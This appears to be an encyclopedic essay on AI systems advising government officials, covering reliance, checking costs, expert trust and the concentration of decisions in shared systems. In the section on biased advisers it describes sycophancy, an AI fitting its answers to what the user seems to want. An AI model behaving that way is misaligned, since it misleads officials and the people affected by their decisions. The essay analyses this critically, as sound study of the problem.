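# AI systems as advisers to decision-makers: reliance, checking and the concentration of decisions

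## What an AI adviser is and why officials consult one

An AI adviser is an AI system whose output informs a decision that a person formally makes. That person may be a minister weighing a policy, a judge setting bail or a clerk processing benefit claims. The output may be a number, a paragraph or a draft letter. Governments have used scoring formulas and rule-based programs in this way for decades. Most newer advisers are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large collections of text and answer questions in ordinary prose.

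A caseworker in Los Angeles might ask a chatbot whether a client claiming food stamps (SNAP, the US food assistance programme) can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. If the chatbot answers that the deduction is valid, it is right for a client who is over 60 or has a legal disability but wrong for a 45-year-old without a disability, and the wording may not reveal the error. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, put this question to caseworkers from nonprofit organisations, who often guide clients through a dozen or more programmes and cannot be expert in all of them.

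An eligibility worker in a government agency, rather than the caseworker, decides the application, so the chatbot's answer may pass through a caseworker and a client before it reaches an official. An official here is anyone who holds public authority to decide, from an eligibility worker to a minister.

### Advising and deciding

An AI adviser leaves the decision to a person, at least formally, whereas a fully automated system settles the case by itself. How much the person decides in practice depends on what they do with the advice, and Canada's federal rules take this into account. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats a decision about a client's rights or interests as partially automated as soon as a system contributes to it. A score, summary or recommendation that an officer sees along the way is enough, even if the officer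 makes the final decision.

The Canadian directive covers systems that assist or replace human judgment. It does not cover a program that checks whether an applicant has turned 18, where a regulation sets that age, because the check involves no judgment. Nor does it cover a summary of a news article for colleagues, but it does cover a summary of a client's file for the officer who determines eligibility, even if the same software produces both. Systems that support policy decisions are also excluded, although the government encourages departments to comply voluntarily. A minister who asks a chatbot how to reform housing benefit may therefore receive advice that affects far more people than any single claim, with fewer of these safeguards.

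Advising is hardest to separate from deciding when the adviser writes the text the official works from. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two such tools in Britain's asylum system as aids. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, and the other finds and summarises policy information about countries of origin. In the Home Office's written answer to Parliament, *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris stated that decision-makers cannot use the interview summary tool to decide a claim. The immigration-law service EIN reported on a legal opinion written for the Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organisation, in which lawyers argued that both tools filter what the decision-maker considers because they create new text, whereas an index would only organise existing material.

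An AI tool can influence a decision without making it. Suppose an applicant mentions a brother's arrest once in a long interview, and the tool's summary leaves it out. The official still makes the decision, but an official who reads only the summary will weigh the claim without the arrest and have no sign that anything is missing. Reading the transcript as well would fix this, but would take the time the tool was meant to save. An assurance that officials make the decisions does not establish how often they check the transcript.

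### The forms that advice takes

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. A system may do much of the analysis without selecting a decision. The common forms of AI advice are spread across these functions, and each form hides something different from the official.

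| Form | What the official receives | Example | What may stay out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search answer | A passage or short answer from a body of documents | Policy information on an asylum seeker's country of origin | Documents that the search missed |
| Summary | A shorter version of a longer record | The main points of an interview transcript | Details that the summary omits |
| Risk score | A number or category for a person or case | The probability that a transaction is fraudulent | Facts about the case that the score ignores |
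| Forecast | An estimate of something still to come | The number of school places a city will need next year | The assumptions behind the estimate |
| Recommendation | One or more proposed courses of action | Approve or refuse a benefit application | Options that the system never considered |
| Draft | Text for the official to edit | A first version of a briefing or letter | Other ways of framing the matter |

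Search answers mainly help officials acquire information, though an LLM that condenses what it finds is already doing some analysis. Summaries, scores and forecasts are analysis, and a recommendation is part of selecting a decision. Drafts are harder to classify, because a draft can supply the words that carry out a decision before the official has quite made it. Irish departments have met this difficulty in writing their AI policies. Many bar AI from generating official documents, yet some allow it to produce first drafts if staff review the text and take responsibility for it, according to The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI* (2026). A reviewer can correct every sentence of such a draft without changing which options it mentions.

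Advice that is further removed from the final decision, such as a summary, is not necessarily safer than a recommendation. An official can see a recommendation and disagree with it, but may not notice what a summary has left out.

### Why one person's knowledge runs out

Officials took advice long before computers existed. The classic account of why they need it comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. Economists had long assumed an "economic man" who knows his options and can work out which serves him best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon spelled out how much this demands. The chooser must specify every possible outcome, rank them all consistently and, in the usual version of the theory, know how probable each one is. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or could do, such computations in choices of any complexity. He thought that "economic man" needed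 revising, and so did "administrative man", the model of an official used in theories of administration.

His alternative starts from two sets. Let *A* contain every course of action open to a person, and let *Å* be the smaller set that the person actually considers. Each action *a* can lead to a set of outcomes, *S*ₐ, which the person may know only roughly. The person does not look for the best action. He or she divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, and searches for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory:

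*S*ₐ ⊆ *S*′, where *S*′ is a set of satisfactory outcomes.

When people examine options one after another, they take the first satisfactory one. If they find none, they can consider more options or lower their standard of what is satisfactory. This can save a great deal of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By searching only for a clearly good position, he could reduce the number of lines of play he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two test cases.

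In his paper, Simon wrote of "limited" rationality. The idea is now called bounded rationality, and settling on an option that is good enough is called satisficing. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* briefly explains both.

An adviser can add an option to *Å* that the official had not thought of, or make *S*ₐ more precise by telling the official what an option would lead to. The chatbot in the food stamp case does the second. The caseworker already knows that the client could claim the deduction, but doesn't know the rule that determines whether the claim will succeed. But satisficing also applies to the search for advice, so an official who stops at the first acceptable course of action may also stop at the first answer that sounds acceptable.

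Bounded rationality also helps to explain how government offices are organised. Simon observed that if people had the complete rationality assumed by classical theory, the problems of an organisation's internal structure would largely disappear. Departments divide knowledge among people because nobody can hold all of it. Staff read the files, specialists make the estimates, and a committee brings together members who know different things. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) describes a wider circle around legislators, in which staff, party analysts, lobbyists and think tanks filter and frame information for them. But specialists are expensive, committees are slow, and lobbyists serve their clients' interests. Officials already received filtered information before AI, since a civil servant's two-page brief also determines much of what a minister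 sees.

### What differs when the adviser is a machine

The most obvious difference between an AI adviser and a human one is breadth. A tax lawyer knows tax law, while a single chatbot will answer questions on tax, asylum and water quality. It may be better at some subjects than others. Simon guessed in 1955 that a computer and a human who took a comprehensive intelligence test would excel and fail on different parts of it. If their abilities do differ in this way, an official and a chatbot may make up for each other's weaknesses, provided the official knows what the chatbot's weaknesses are.

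AI tools are fast and cheap enough that officials can ask for advice more often. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reported that the British government has an AI tool called Consult for analysing replies to public consultations, and that the government says it sped up the analysis of more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector. Once a department has a chatbot, one more question costs it very little, so officials can seek advice on matters that would never have justified a consultant's fee. Ministers can also depend on AI advice without using a chatbot themselves. According to the same article, Britain's technology secretary and its AI minister do not use chatbots for ministerial business, but their officials use AI tools in the work that the two ministers direct.

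A politician can look at a human adviser's track record, affiliations and political commitments. Lucau and Voicu argue that the politician cannot inspect an LLM's training data or the procedures that shaped its answers, and that its fluent prose may hide gaps in the facts. A chatbot may also deliver a wrong answer in the same even tone as a right one, without the nervousness that gives some warning of a junior analyst's weak answer. A department could build a track record for its system by keeping and marking the answers, but a new version may behave differently. Lucau and Voicu also acknowledge that an LLM may raise considerations the legislator would not otherwise have met.

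One AI system can advise thousands of offices at once. After a directive from President Trump, the US State Department replaced Anthropic's Claude with an OpenAI model in its internal chatbot, which left the chatbot with information only up to May 2024, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available*. The switch changed the advice for everyone in the department who used the chatbot, whereas a new human adviser changes it in one office. Private ownership of such systems has also become a political issue. US lawmakers have questioned the president's reported reliance on a privately controlled chatbot in foreign policy, according to Digital Journal's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026).

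### Reliance, checkability and concentration

*Reliance* means letting advice determine or change one's decision. A caseworker has relied on a chatbot if she meant to tell a client that travel costs do not count but, after reading its answer, says that they do. *Overreliance* is following wrong advice, as when the caseworker accepts the deduction for the 45-year-old without a disability. *Underreliance* is rejecting correct advice, as when she refuses to believe the chatbot and the client is 70. Research on automation has long recognised both errors. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Gosciak and colleagues found both errors among the caseworkers they studied.

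*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. For example, an officer might approve a claim the system rated low-risk even though the file contains an altered payslip, or never open the payslip because no warning appeared. Officials can also rely too much on a tool without this bias. If a tool is right 99 times in 100 and a check would take a day, following the tool may be sensible, even though one case in 100 will still go wrong.

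*Checkability* is how well a user can tell whether advice is right without redoing all the work behind it. An answer that quotes the rule on medical deductions and cites its source takes a minute to check, but checking a claim that a 60-page transcript contains nothing relevant may require reading the whole transcript.

*Concentration of decisions* means that many decisions depend on a few systems that few people can inspect or change. If every benefits office in a country asks the same chatbot about travel costs, one mistaken rule can produce the same wrong answer in all of them.

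### Three questions and the evidence for them

Whether AI advice improves government depends on three questions. How much does it make up for what an individual official does not know? When can the official check the advice, and so have good reason to rely on it? What happens to a government when many of its decisions rest on a few systems that hardly anyone can examine?

Theory, mostly from economics and statistics, can show when another opinion adds knowledge, when a check is worth doing and when shared errors accumulate. Whether those conditions hold in a particular benefits office has to be tested. Tests of AI systems without users measure how accurate the answers are and whether different systems make the same mistakes. Leaving out the person who reads the answer is a serious omission, because Gosciak and colleagues found that gains in a chatbot's accuracy do not pass directly to the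 caseworkers who use it.

Controlled experiments include the person making the decision. Because researchers assign the advice at random, they can attribute a difference in decisions to it, though participants often work through prepared questions with no real claimant waiting. Studies of actual use involve real claimants and deadlines, but they usually can't reliably establish what the official would have decided without the advice. The cases that reach the public may also be disproportionately those that went wrong.

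Surveys and disclosures mainly provide evidence about concentration, because they can show which systems officials use and who has access to the records. But officials may misreport their habits, and governments may withhold documents. Laws and guidance set out what officials must do before they act on AI advice. Checking whether officials comply requires an audit, in which someone other than the user examines the records or the system itself.

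## Theory: when advice adds knowledge and when it can be checked

Simon explained why one official cannot know enough to decide alone, and the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central office could know enough either. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek addressed a dispute of his day over whether one authority should direct a whole economy or many people should plan separately. He thought the answer depended mainly on which arrangement would make fuller use of what people already know.

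### What a central adviser cannot know

Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose them. But an economy also depends on what he called "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper earns a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half-empty. A factory manager knows of a machine that nobody is using this week. Almost everyone knows something like this that others don't, and society benefits from it only if they make the decision themselves or cooperate with whoever does.

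A central office cannot simply collect this knowledge. Circumstances change, and a report may arrive too late to act on. Statistics also lose much of it, because compiling them means grouping things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter a great deal for a particular decision. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". The philosopher Michael Polanyi later described a further obstacle in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): people know more than they can tell. An experienced housing officer may sense that a tenant is in trouble without being able to say why.

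An LLM is strongest on the knowledge that Hayek attributed to experts, such as published science and general rules. It also has some local knowledge, because people write about local matters in council minutes and newspapers, but only up to the end of its training data.

An office can give the system more information. A caseworker can paste in a client's file, and a department can connect a chatbot to a list of today's vacant hostel beds. This weakens Hayek's point about statistics, because an LLM can read a note that the bus no longer stops near a client's clinic without anyone first turning the note into a category. A ministry could have a system read a million such notes.

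But someone has to notice that the bus has stopped running and write it down, and people sometimes have reasons to withhold information. A claimant may hide a debt, and a hospital manager may not report spare beds for fear of losing them. An LLM also cannot read what the housing officer never managed to put into words. An AI adviser is therefore likely to be weakest where the decisive fact is very recent or unrecorded, and its answer may not show that anything is missing.

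AI advice can still help a decision-maker who has local knowledge. Hayek wrote that the man on the spot cannot decide on local knowledge alone and needs some information from elsewhere. In a market, prices supply that information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without needing to know why it is scarce. A chatbot that explains a benefit rule to a caseworker likewise brings general knowledge to the person who knows the client. The same software could instead send the client's file to a head office, where someone who has never met the client decides the claim. Hayek's reasoning favours giving the chatbot to the caseworker.

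### Missing facts and contested aims

Hayek was also concerned with ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". An adviser can supply a missing fact, but that may not settle a disagreement about ends.

Suppose a health minister has money for one new clinic. It could shorten the journeys of 20,000 people in a town by ten minutes each, or those of 500 people on an island by three hours each. An AI adviser may provide facts that the minister lacks, such as travel times, patient numbers and building costs. Two ministers who agree on every figure can still choose differently, because they disagree about how much a long journey for a few people matters. The adviser could add facts about residents' preferences by summarising what they say they want, but the minister would still have to decide how much weight the islanders deserve.

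A recommendation can hide this step. If a chatbot recommends building in the town, its answer implies some weighting of the two groups, and a minister who accepts the answer as expertise accepts the weighting too. Asking only for the consequences of each option helps to separate facts from aims, though even a list of consequences reflects some view of what is worth listing.

### When an official improves on the adviser

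Accuracy has a clear meaning only for questions with a right answer, such as whether a client can deduct travel costs. For a yes/no question of this kind, let *a* be the adviser's accuracy, *f* the share of its right answers that the official wrongly overrides, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that the official catches. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes/no question leaves the right one, so the accuracy of the official's final decisions is

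*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Suppose the adviser is right 85% of the time, and the official overrides 20% of its right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 questions, the adviser answers 850 correctly. The official overrides 170 of those answers and corrects 75 of the other 150, which leaves 755 right decisions, or 75.5%. If the official would have scored 70% alone, the advice has helped, which researchers call *augmentation*. But the office would have scored 85% by following the adviser every time, so it has not achieved *synergy*, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either one alone.

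The official adds accuracy only by rescuing more answers than he or she spoils. This requires (1 − *a*)*c* to be larger than *af*, which is the same as

*c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The better the adviser, the harder this is to meet.

| Adviser's accuracy | *c*/*f* must exceed | Highest tolerable *f* if the official catches half the errors | Highest tolerable *f* if the official catches every error |
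|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 21% | 43% |
| 85% | 5.7 | 8.8% | 18% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The official in the example overrides 20% of right answers, so even catching every mistake would not be enough to beat the adviser.

An official who is less accurate than the adviser has to know when to disagree, because being more stubborn or more trusting does not help by itself. Suppose this official first answers each question alone, with 70% accuracy and with errors unrelated to the adviser's, and then keeps the original answer in a fixed share of disagreements. The official will disagree with 70% of the adviser's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. The ratio *c*/*f* is therefore 70/30, or about 2.3, whatever that share is. This is too low to improve on any adviser that is right more than 70% of the time.

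The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of such knowledge in 1954. A formula may reliably predict that a certain man will go to the cinema this evening, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Hayek's man on the spot is well placed to know such facts, but officials also risk mistaking ordinary cases for exceptions.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) turned this idea into a theorem in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*. They compared a person's first judgment, the AI system's answer and the final decision, starting with the case where the final decision always matches the answer when the person and the AI agree. The team is then more accurate than either member alone exactly when two conditions hold. First, when the decision follows the person against the AI, the AI must be wrong more often than right. Second, when it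 follows the AI against the person, the person must be wrong more often than right. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the first condition is enough, and it is another form of the *c*/*f* rule.

They also proved that handling advice sensibly in most cases does not guarantee synergy, and the arithmetic above shows why. An official who accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones behaves reasonably in both situations, but is right only 77% of the time with an adviser that is right 85% of the time.

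Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven sets of clinical data. In one, radiologists read knee scans with help from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. They corrected 203 of its wrong answers but rejected 249 of its right ones, and were right 77% of the time, barely above their 76% without help. Campagner and colleagues attribute such results to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it. That explanation does not fit the knee scans very well. The radiologists corrected two-thirds of the system's errors, and did worse than the system because they also rejected a fifth of its right answers.

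### Limits set by shared mistakes

Even an official who always knew whom to believe could not choose the right answer when both had given the wrong one. How often that happens depends on *error correlation*, the extent to which two advisers err on the same questions, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the error rates of the official and the adviser, and *ρ* their error correlation. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use the following expression for the chance that both are wrong:

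*e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

Suppose an official is right 70% of the time alone and an adviser is right 85% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 4.5% of questions, so an office that chose the correct answer whenever either of them gave it would be right 95.5% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the office could be right at most 87.3% of the time, only about two percentage points more than the adviser alone.

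Real officials do not choose flawlessly, so Guo and colleagues looked for a stricter limit. They considered every rule that combines two answers using the confidence attached to each, and showed that no such rule can beat the better member once the correlation between the two members' errors exceeds a threshold. For two equally accurate members who do little better than chance, the threshold is about 0.5. Their simple formula does not work for good advisers. The paper gives a limit of 0.8 for two members who are each 80% accurate, but the formula gives 3.2, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1. At high accuracy, the limit also depends on how well each member's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

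An adviser that expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong shows the official which advice to check, which raises *c* without raising *f* much. Such an adviser may be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that sounds equally sure of everything. Guo and colleagues warn that their bounds may fail for overconfident LLMs, which rarely express low confidence.

The bounds also apply only to combining existing answers, so they do not limit what can be learned in a conversation. For example, a chatbot might prompt the caseworker to ask whether the client has a disability, and the reply could correct a mistake that both the chatbot and the caseworker had made at first.

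The official at the desk does not know *a*, *f* or *c*. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that one can calculate a team's gain only once the right answers are known. The usual measure also leaves out the time and attention needed to achieve the gain. An official with forty files to finish today has to decide which answers are worth checking.

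### When a check is worth its cost

A check costs something every time but helps only when the advice is wrong and the check reveals it. Ignoring for a moment any harm that the check itself might do, it pays on average if

error rate × chance of detection × loss from an error > cost of the check.

Suppose a wrong decision on a benefit claim costs an office £1,000, and a check takes £15 of staff time and detects 80% of errors. If the adviser is wrong 5% of the time, checking saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × £1,000 = £40 per claim, well above its cost. If the adviser's error rate falls to 0.5%, the same check saves only £4 and still costs £15. The check saves as much as it costs when the error rate is just under 1.9%.

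Users who stop checking once the error rate falls below that point may still accept fewer wrong answers than before. Over a million claims, an adviser with a 5% error rate produces 50,000 wrong answers, and checks that detect 80% of them let 10,000 through. With a 0.5% error rate and no checks, 5,000 get through.

The weak point is the 0.5% figure, which somebody has to keep up to date. If every user stops checking, nobody will notice when a software update or a change in the benefit rules pushes the error rate back up to 5%, and 50,000 wrong decisions will go out. An office can guard against this by checking a random sample of 2,000 claims, which should turn up about 8 errors if the rate is still 0.5% and about 80 if it has returned to 5%. The sample costs £30,000, while checking all million claims would cost £15 million. No single check in the sample pays for itself under the rule, but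 together the checks show whether the error rate is still low enough to leave the other claims unchecked.

How much checking is worthwhile also depends on whose losses are counted. If an office wrongly refuses a family benefits, the office may lose £1,000 while the family loses its home. An official who feels the cost of checking but not the family's loss will check too little. Suppose the loss from wrongly refusing someone asylum is £100,000, which is surely too low. Even at an error rate of 0.5%, a check that detects 80% of errors then saves £400 on average, enough to pay for several hours reviewing the interview transcript.

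Checking can also do harm, because an official who looks for mistakes will sometimes reject a right answer. If the adviser's error rate is 0.5% and a check leads the official to reject 1% of right answers, the false alarms cost almost £10 per benefit claim and the detected errors save £4, so the check would make decisions worse even if it were free. The *c*/*f* rule gives the same result, since the ratio here is 80 and would have to be at least 199 to justify checking an adviser that is right 99.5% of the time.

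### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

Some answers are much harder to check than others, and an answer that is hard to find is not necessarily hard to check. A recent example comes from cryptography. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now help to secure much of the web. The published definition of each curve included a starting number, or seed. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, which fed suspicions that it had chosen them to create a back door. According to the best story in circulation, an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had derived them from a joke sentence, perhaps one asking for a pay rise.

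In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found the real origin. It took less than half an hour, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026). The model guessed that the original program had used an ordinary 1990s random number generator. It compared 34 possible combinations with the published seeds and noticed that, in several of them, certain digits were always zero, a pattern typical of one common generator. It then reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to the starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock. The ten starting times it recovered all fell between May 1997 and April 1998.

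Readers can check the answer without repeating this detective work. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes the procedure as simple: start the generator with the time, take its output 20 bytes at a time, and reject each candidate that does not give a valid curve. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer in 2023, wrote his own program to verify the claim. A 20-byte seed has about 10⁴⁸ possible values, so a match by luck is effectively impossible. Nobody has to trust Claude or Anthropic, or understand how the model got the idea. Valsorda published his program, so others can run it without writing their own.

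The check still leaves some questions about the curves open. The procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the standard contains, and Valsorda found no good explanation for why some are missing. Infobae lists other unanswered questions, including where the seed for one curve outside the main group came from. A back door is now much less plausible, since such a simple procedure leaves little room for a hidden design. But this is a judgment about what the NSA could have done, and running the program can confirm only the seeds.

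A forecast that a rise in housing benefit will push up rents by 3% over five years is harder to check. The minister has to decide this spring, so waiting to see what happens would defeat the purpose of the forecast. Even after five years, nobody could observe what rents would have done without the change. An economist can check the data and the arithmetic, and test whether the same method would have predicted the effects of earlier reforms. These checks are useful, but they may take longer than the decision allows, and a forecast can pass them all and still be wrong.

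An office can sometimes make an AI system's answer easier to check by changing the question. If an official asks whether an interview transcript supports a claim, the answer is likely to be a yes or no that the official can test only by reading the whole transcript. If the official instead asks for every passage that mentions a relative, with page numbers, they can easily check the passages the system found, but this won't reveal any it missed.

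### How a novice can judge an expert

Officials who cannot check an answer can still ask whether to trust its source. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), in which a novice has to choose between two experts who disagree about a subject the novice does not understand well enough to settle alone. Goldman named five sources of evidence that might help: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, assessments by people able to judge expertise, signs of interest or bias, and the experts' past records.

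A novice often cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps avoiding them. Goldman saw that this evidence is weak, since a quick and smooth reply may show only skill in debate. It is even weaker with LLMs, because they produce smooth replies on almost any subject and their explanations may not describe how they reached their answers. Campagner and colleagues cite a growing body of research on the risk that machine explanations can increase deference because they are persuasive. One advantage of an AI adviser over a consultant is that an official can ask it for the best case against its own recommendation and have the reply within a minute, with no one's reputation at stake.

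Goldman was wary of trusting a claim because many people agree with it. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. Another person's agreement with an expert is further evidence only if that person would be more likely to agree when the expert is right than when the expert is wrong. An official who puts the same question to a second chatbot should therefore ask whether it could have avoided the first one's mistake. If both systems were trained on much the same text, they may make the same mistake.

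Third-party assessments such as degrees and professional licences help people choose a doctor, and test scores and audits play a similar part for AI systems. But we can infer more about a person from a licence than about a chatbot from an exam score. Someone who has passed the bar exam can usually also work out a client's age from a file, whereas an LLM may do brilliantly on the exam and get the age wrong. Ferrario and colleagues propose assessing the person and the AI system together as a single process. Evidence that the process is reliable includes its past accuracy, its fit with the standards of the field, and how the institution around it trains staff, records mistakes and handles software updates. On this view, a claimant might have good reason to accept decisions from an office that reviews its chatbot's advice well, even if the chatbot alone would not deserve the same confidence.

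Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, and he explained how someone without expertise could assess them. A layperson cannot work out when the next solar eclipse will occur, but can look at the sky on the day an astronomer has named. A department that marks its AI adviser's answers can build a far longer record than any person has, though Ferrario and colleagues caution that little is known about how well such results hold up after an update or a change in users' habits. The record is also biased because it contains only answers that someone could eventually mark, and these tend to be the easy ones to check. Ten thousand correct answers about travel deductions are very little evidence of how reliable a rent forecast is, and the minister needs a record most for the forecast.

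### An adviser whose interests differ

The remaining item on Goldman's list is signs of interest and bias. Economists have a precise account of what a biased adviser can still convey. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel described an adviser who knows something a decision-maker does not. The adviser can send any message without effort or penalty, and the decision-maker cannot verify it. Both know how far their interests differ.

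Suppose an official's best budget for a flood defence scheme is equally likely to be anywhere between £0 and £100 million. The adviser knows the best figure but would always prefer £10 million more. If the official believed every number, an adviser who knew that the best figure was £40 million would say £50 million. The official would expect this and subtract £10 million, so the adviser would say £60 million, and the official would subtract more, so the official cannot believe any precise figure.

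A vague message can be credible. If the adviser can say only "low", for any figure below £30 million, or "high", for any figure above it, the official responds with the middle of the reported range, £15 million or £65 million. An adviser who knows that the best figure is £20 million wants £30 million. He truthfully says "low", because £15 million is closer to what he wants than £65 million is. The boundary is £30 million because an adviser who knows that this is the best figure wants £40 million, which is equally far from both budgets. In this version of the model, the adviser can use at most two distinct messages when he wants £10 million more than the best figure. Finer distinctions are possible when the difference is smaller, and no message is informative once it reaches £25 million.

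The official in this example gets less information because of the bias, but is never systematically deceived, since both sides know about the bias and the official allows for it. The assumption that both sides know about the bias fits AI advisers poorly. An AI system can give biased advice without having interests of its own, because its developer's choices about training and instructions can affect the answers, and a commercial developer may gain more from some decisions than from others. An official who does not know the direction or size of the bias cannot correct for it. If the official simply believes a figure that is £10 million too high, the scheme gets £10 million too much.

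The adviser in Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model cares about the decision itself, whereas an AI system may be tuned to please its user. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to want. A minister who asks why a cut will save money and an opponent who asks why it will not may get equally good lists of reasons, leaving neither with much knowledge about the cut. In the model, advice becomes more informative as the adviser's interests approach the official's, but an official with a sycophantic adviser may mistake its perfect agreement for confirmation.

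Officials can reduce this problem by asking neutral questions, or by having someone ask the question both ways and comparing the answers. This is easier for a caseworker, who can leave her own opinion out of the prompt, than for a minister, whose opinions are in speeches and newspapers and so perhaps in the training data.

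## Theory: how decisions become concentrated in a few systems

The calculations so far have concerned one official and one adviser. When thousands of officials consult the same system, their decisions can depend on it in three ways. One mistake can reach every office at once (*shared errors*). Officials can become unable to decide without the system (*lost capacity*). Whoever trains the system or writes its instructions can gain influence over everything its users decide (*control*). Each can occur without the others. A perfectly accurate system makes no shared errors, but officials who use it may still forget how to do the work, and its supplier could still alter it later.

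### One hundred agencies and one adviser

Suppose 100 agencies face the same question, such as whether a new court ruling lets claimants deduct travel costs, and each consults an adviser that errs on 5% of such questions. On average, five agencies will get the answer wrong whether they share one adviser or use 100 unrelated ones, but sharing changes how the errors are spread across questions. With unrelated advisers, between one and nine agencies go wrong on about 97% of questions, and the chance that all 100 go wrong is about 1 in 10¹³⁰. With a shared adviser, all 100 go wrong on 5% of questions and none do on the rest.

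If each mistake costs an agency £1 million, the average loss is £5 million either way. The spread matters when agencies rely on each other for help. If five hospital authorities out of 100 underestimate how many beds they will need this winter, their neighbours can take some of the patients, but if all 100 do, none will have beds to spare. Shared mistakes are also harder to notice, because no office gives a different answer that might prompt someone to ask which is right.

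All this assumes that the agencies ask the same question. When caseworkers use one system to read different files, its mistakes may be scattered much like a clerk's, unless many of the files share a feature it misreads. The danger is therefore greatest for advice on rules and for national forecasts, where agencies are more likely to ask the same question.

Most real advisers are neither identical nor unrelated. If *n* equally accurate advisers have the same error correlation *r* between every pair, a simple formula gives the number of unrelated advisers to which they are equivalent:

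effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The share of *n* advisers that err on a question has a variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, where σ² is the variance for a single adviser and *r* is the correlation between any two advisers' errors. For *m* advisers with uncorrelated errors, the variance is σ²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal gives *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

| Error correlation | Effective number from 100 advisers | Effective number from 1,000 advisers |
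|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number of independent advisers never exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between the advisers' errors, however many advisers a government buys. As it adds advisers, it soon gains more from finding ones that make different errors than from increasing their number.

The formula can understate the risk of a total failure. Suppose 100 advisers copy one common source on half of all questions and work independently on the rest. Their error correlation is 0.5, so under the formula they count as about two unrelated advisers. If every adviser has a 5% error rate, two unrelated advisers would both be wrong on 0.25% of questions, but these 100 would all be wrong together on 2.5%. The value of *r* is also open to dispute. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan,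 2026) shows that estimates depend heavily on what the analyst treats as independence.

### When a better adviser leaves everyone worse off

A shared adviser can do harm even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this for a model of hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff, whose mistakes are unrelated to the other firm's, or use a more accurate ranking from a vendor that gives everyone the same list. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available.

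One type of ranking they studied is the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. For example, suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either of two agencies. Each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely for an agency's own panel and 0.46 times as likely for the shared system. The system is slightly more accurate, putting the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a panel. The average value of an agency's hire is then as follows.

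| The agency's choice | If the other agency uses its own panel | If the other agency uses the shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Own panel | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Shared system | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each agency does better by switching to the system, whatever the other does, so both switch. Each then ends up with 61.8, down from 62.1.

The loss comes from the agency that hires last. If it shares a list with the first agency, it has to take the second name, with no new information about that person. A separate panel would reassess the remaining candidates, and if it disagreed with the first agency about who was best, its favourite would still be available. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow down every driver.

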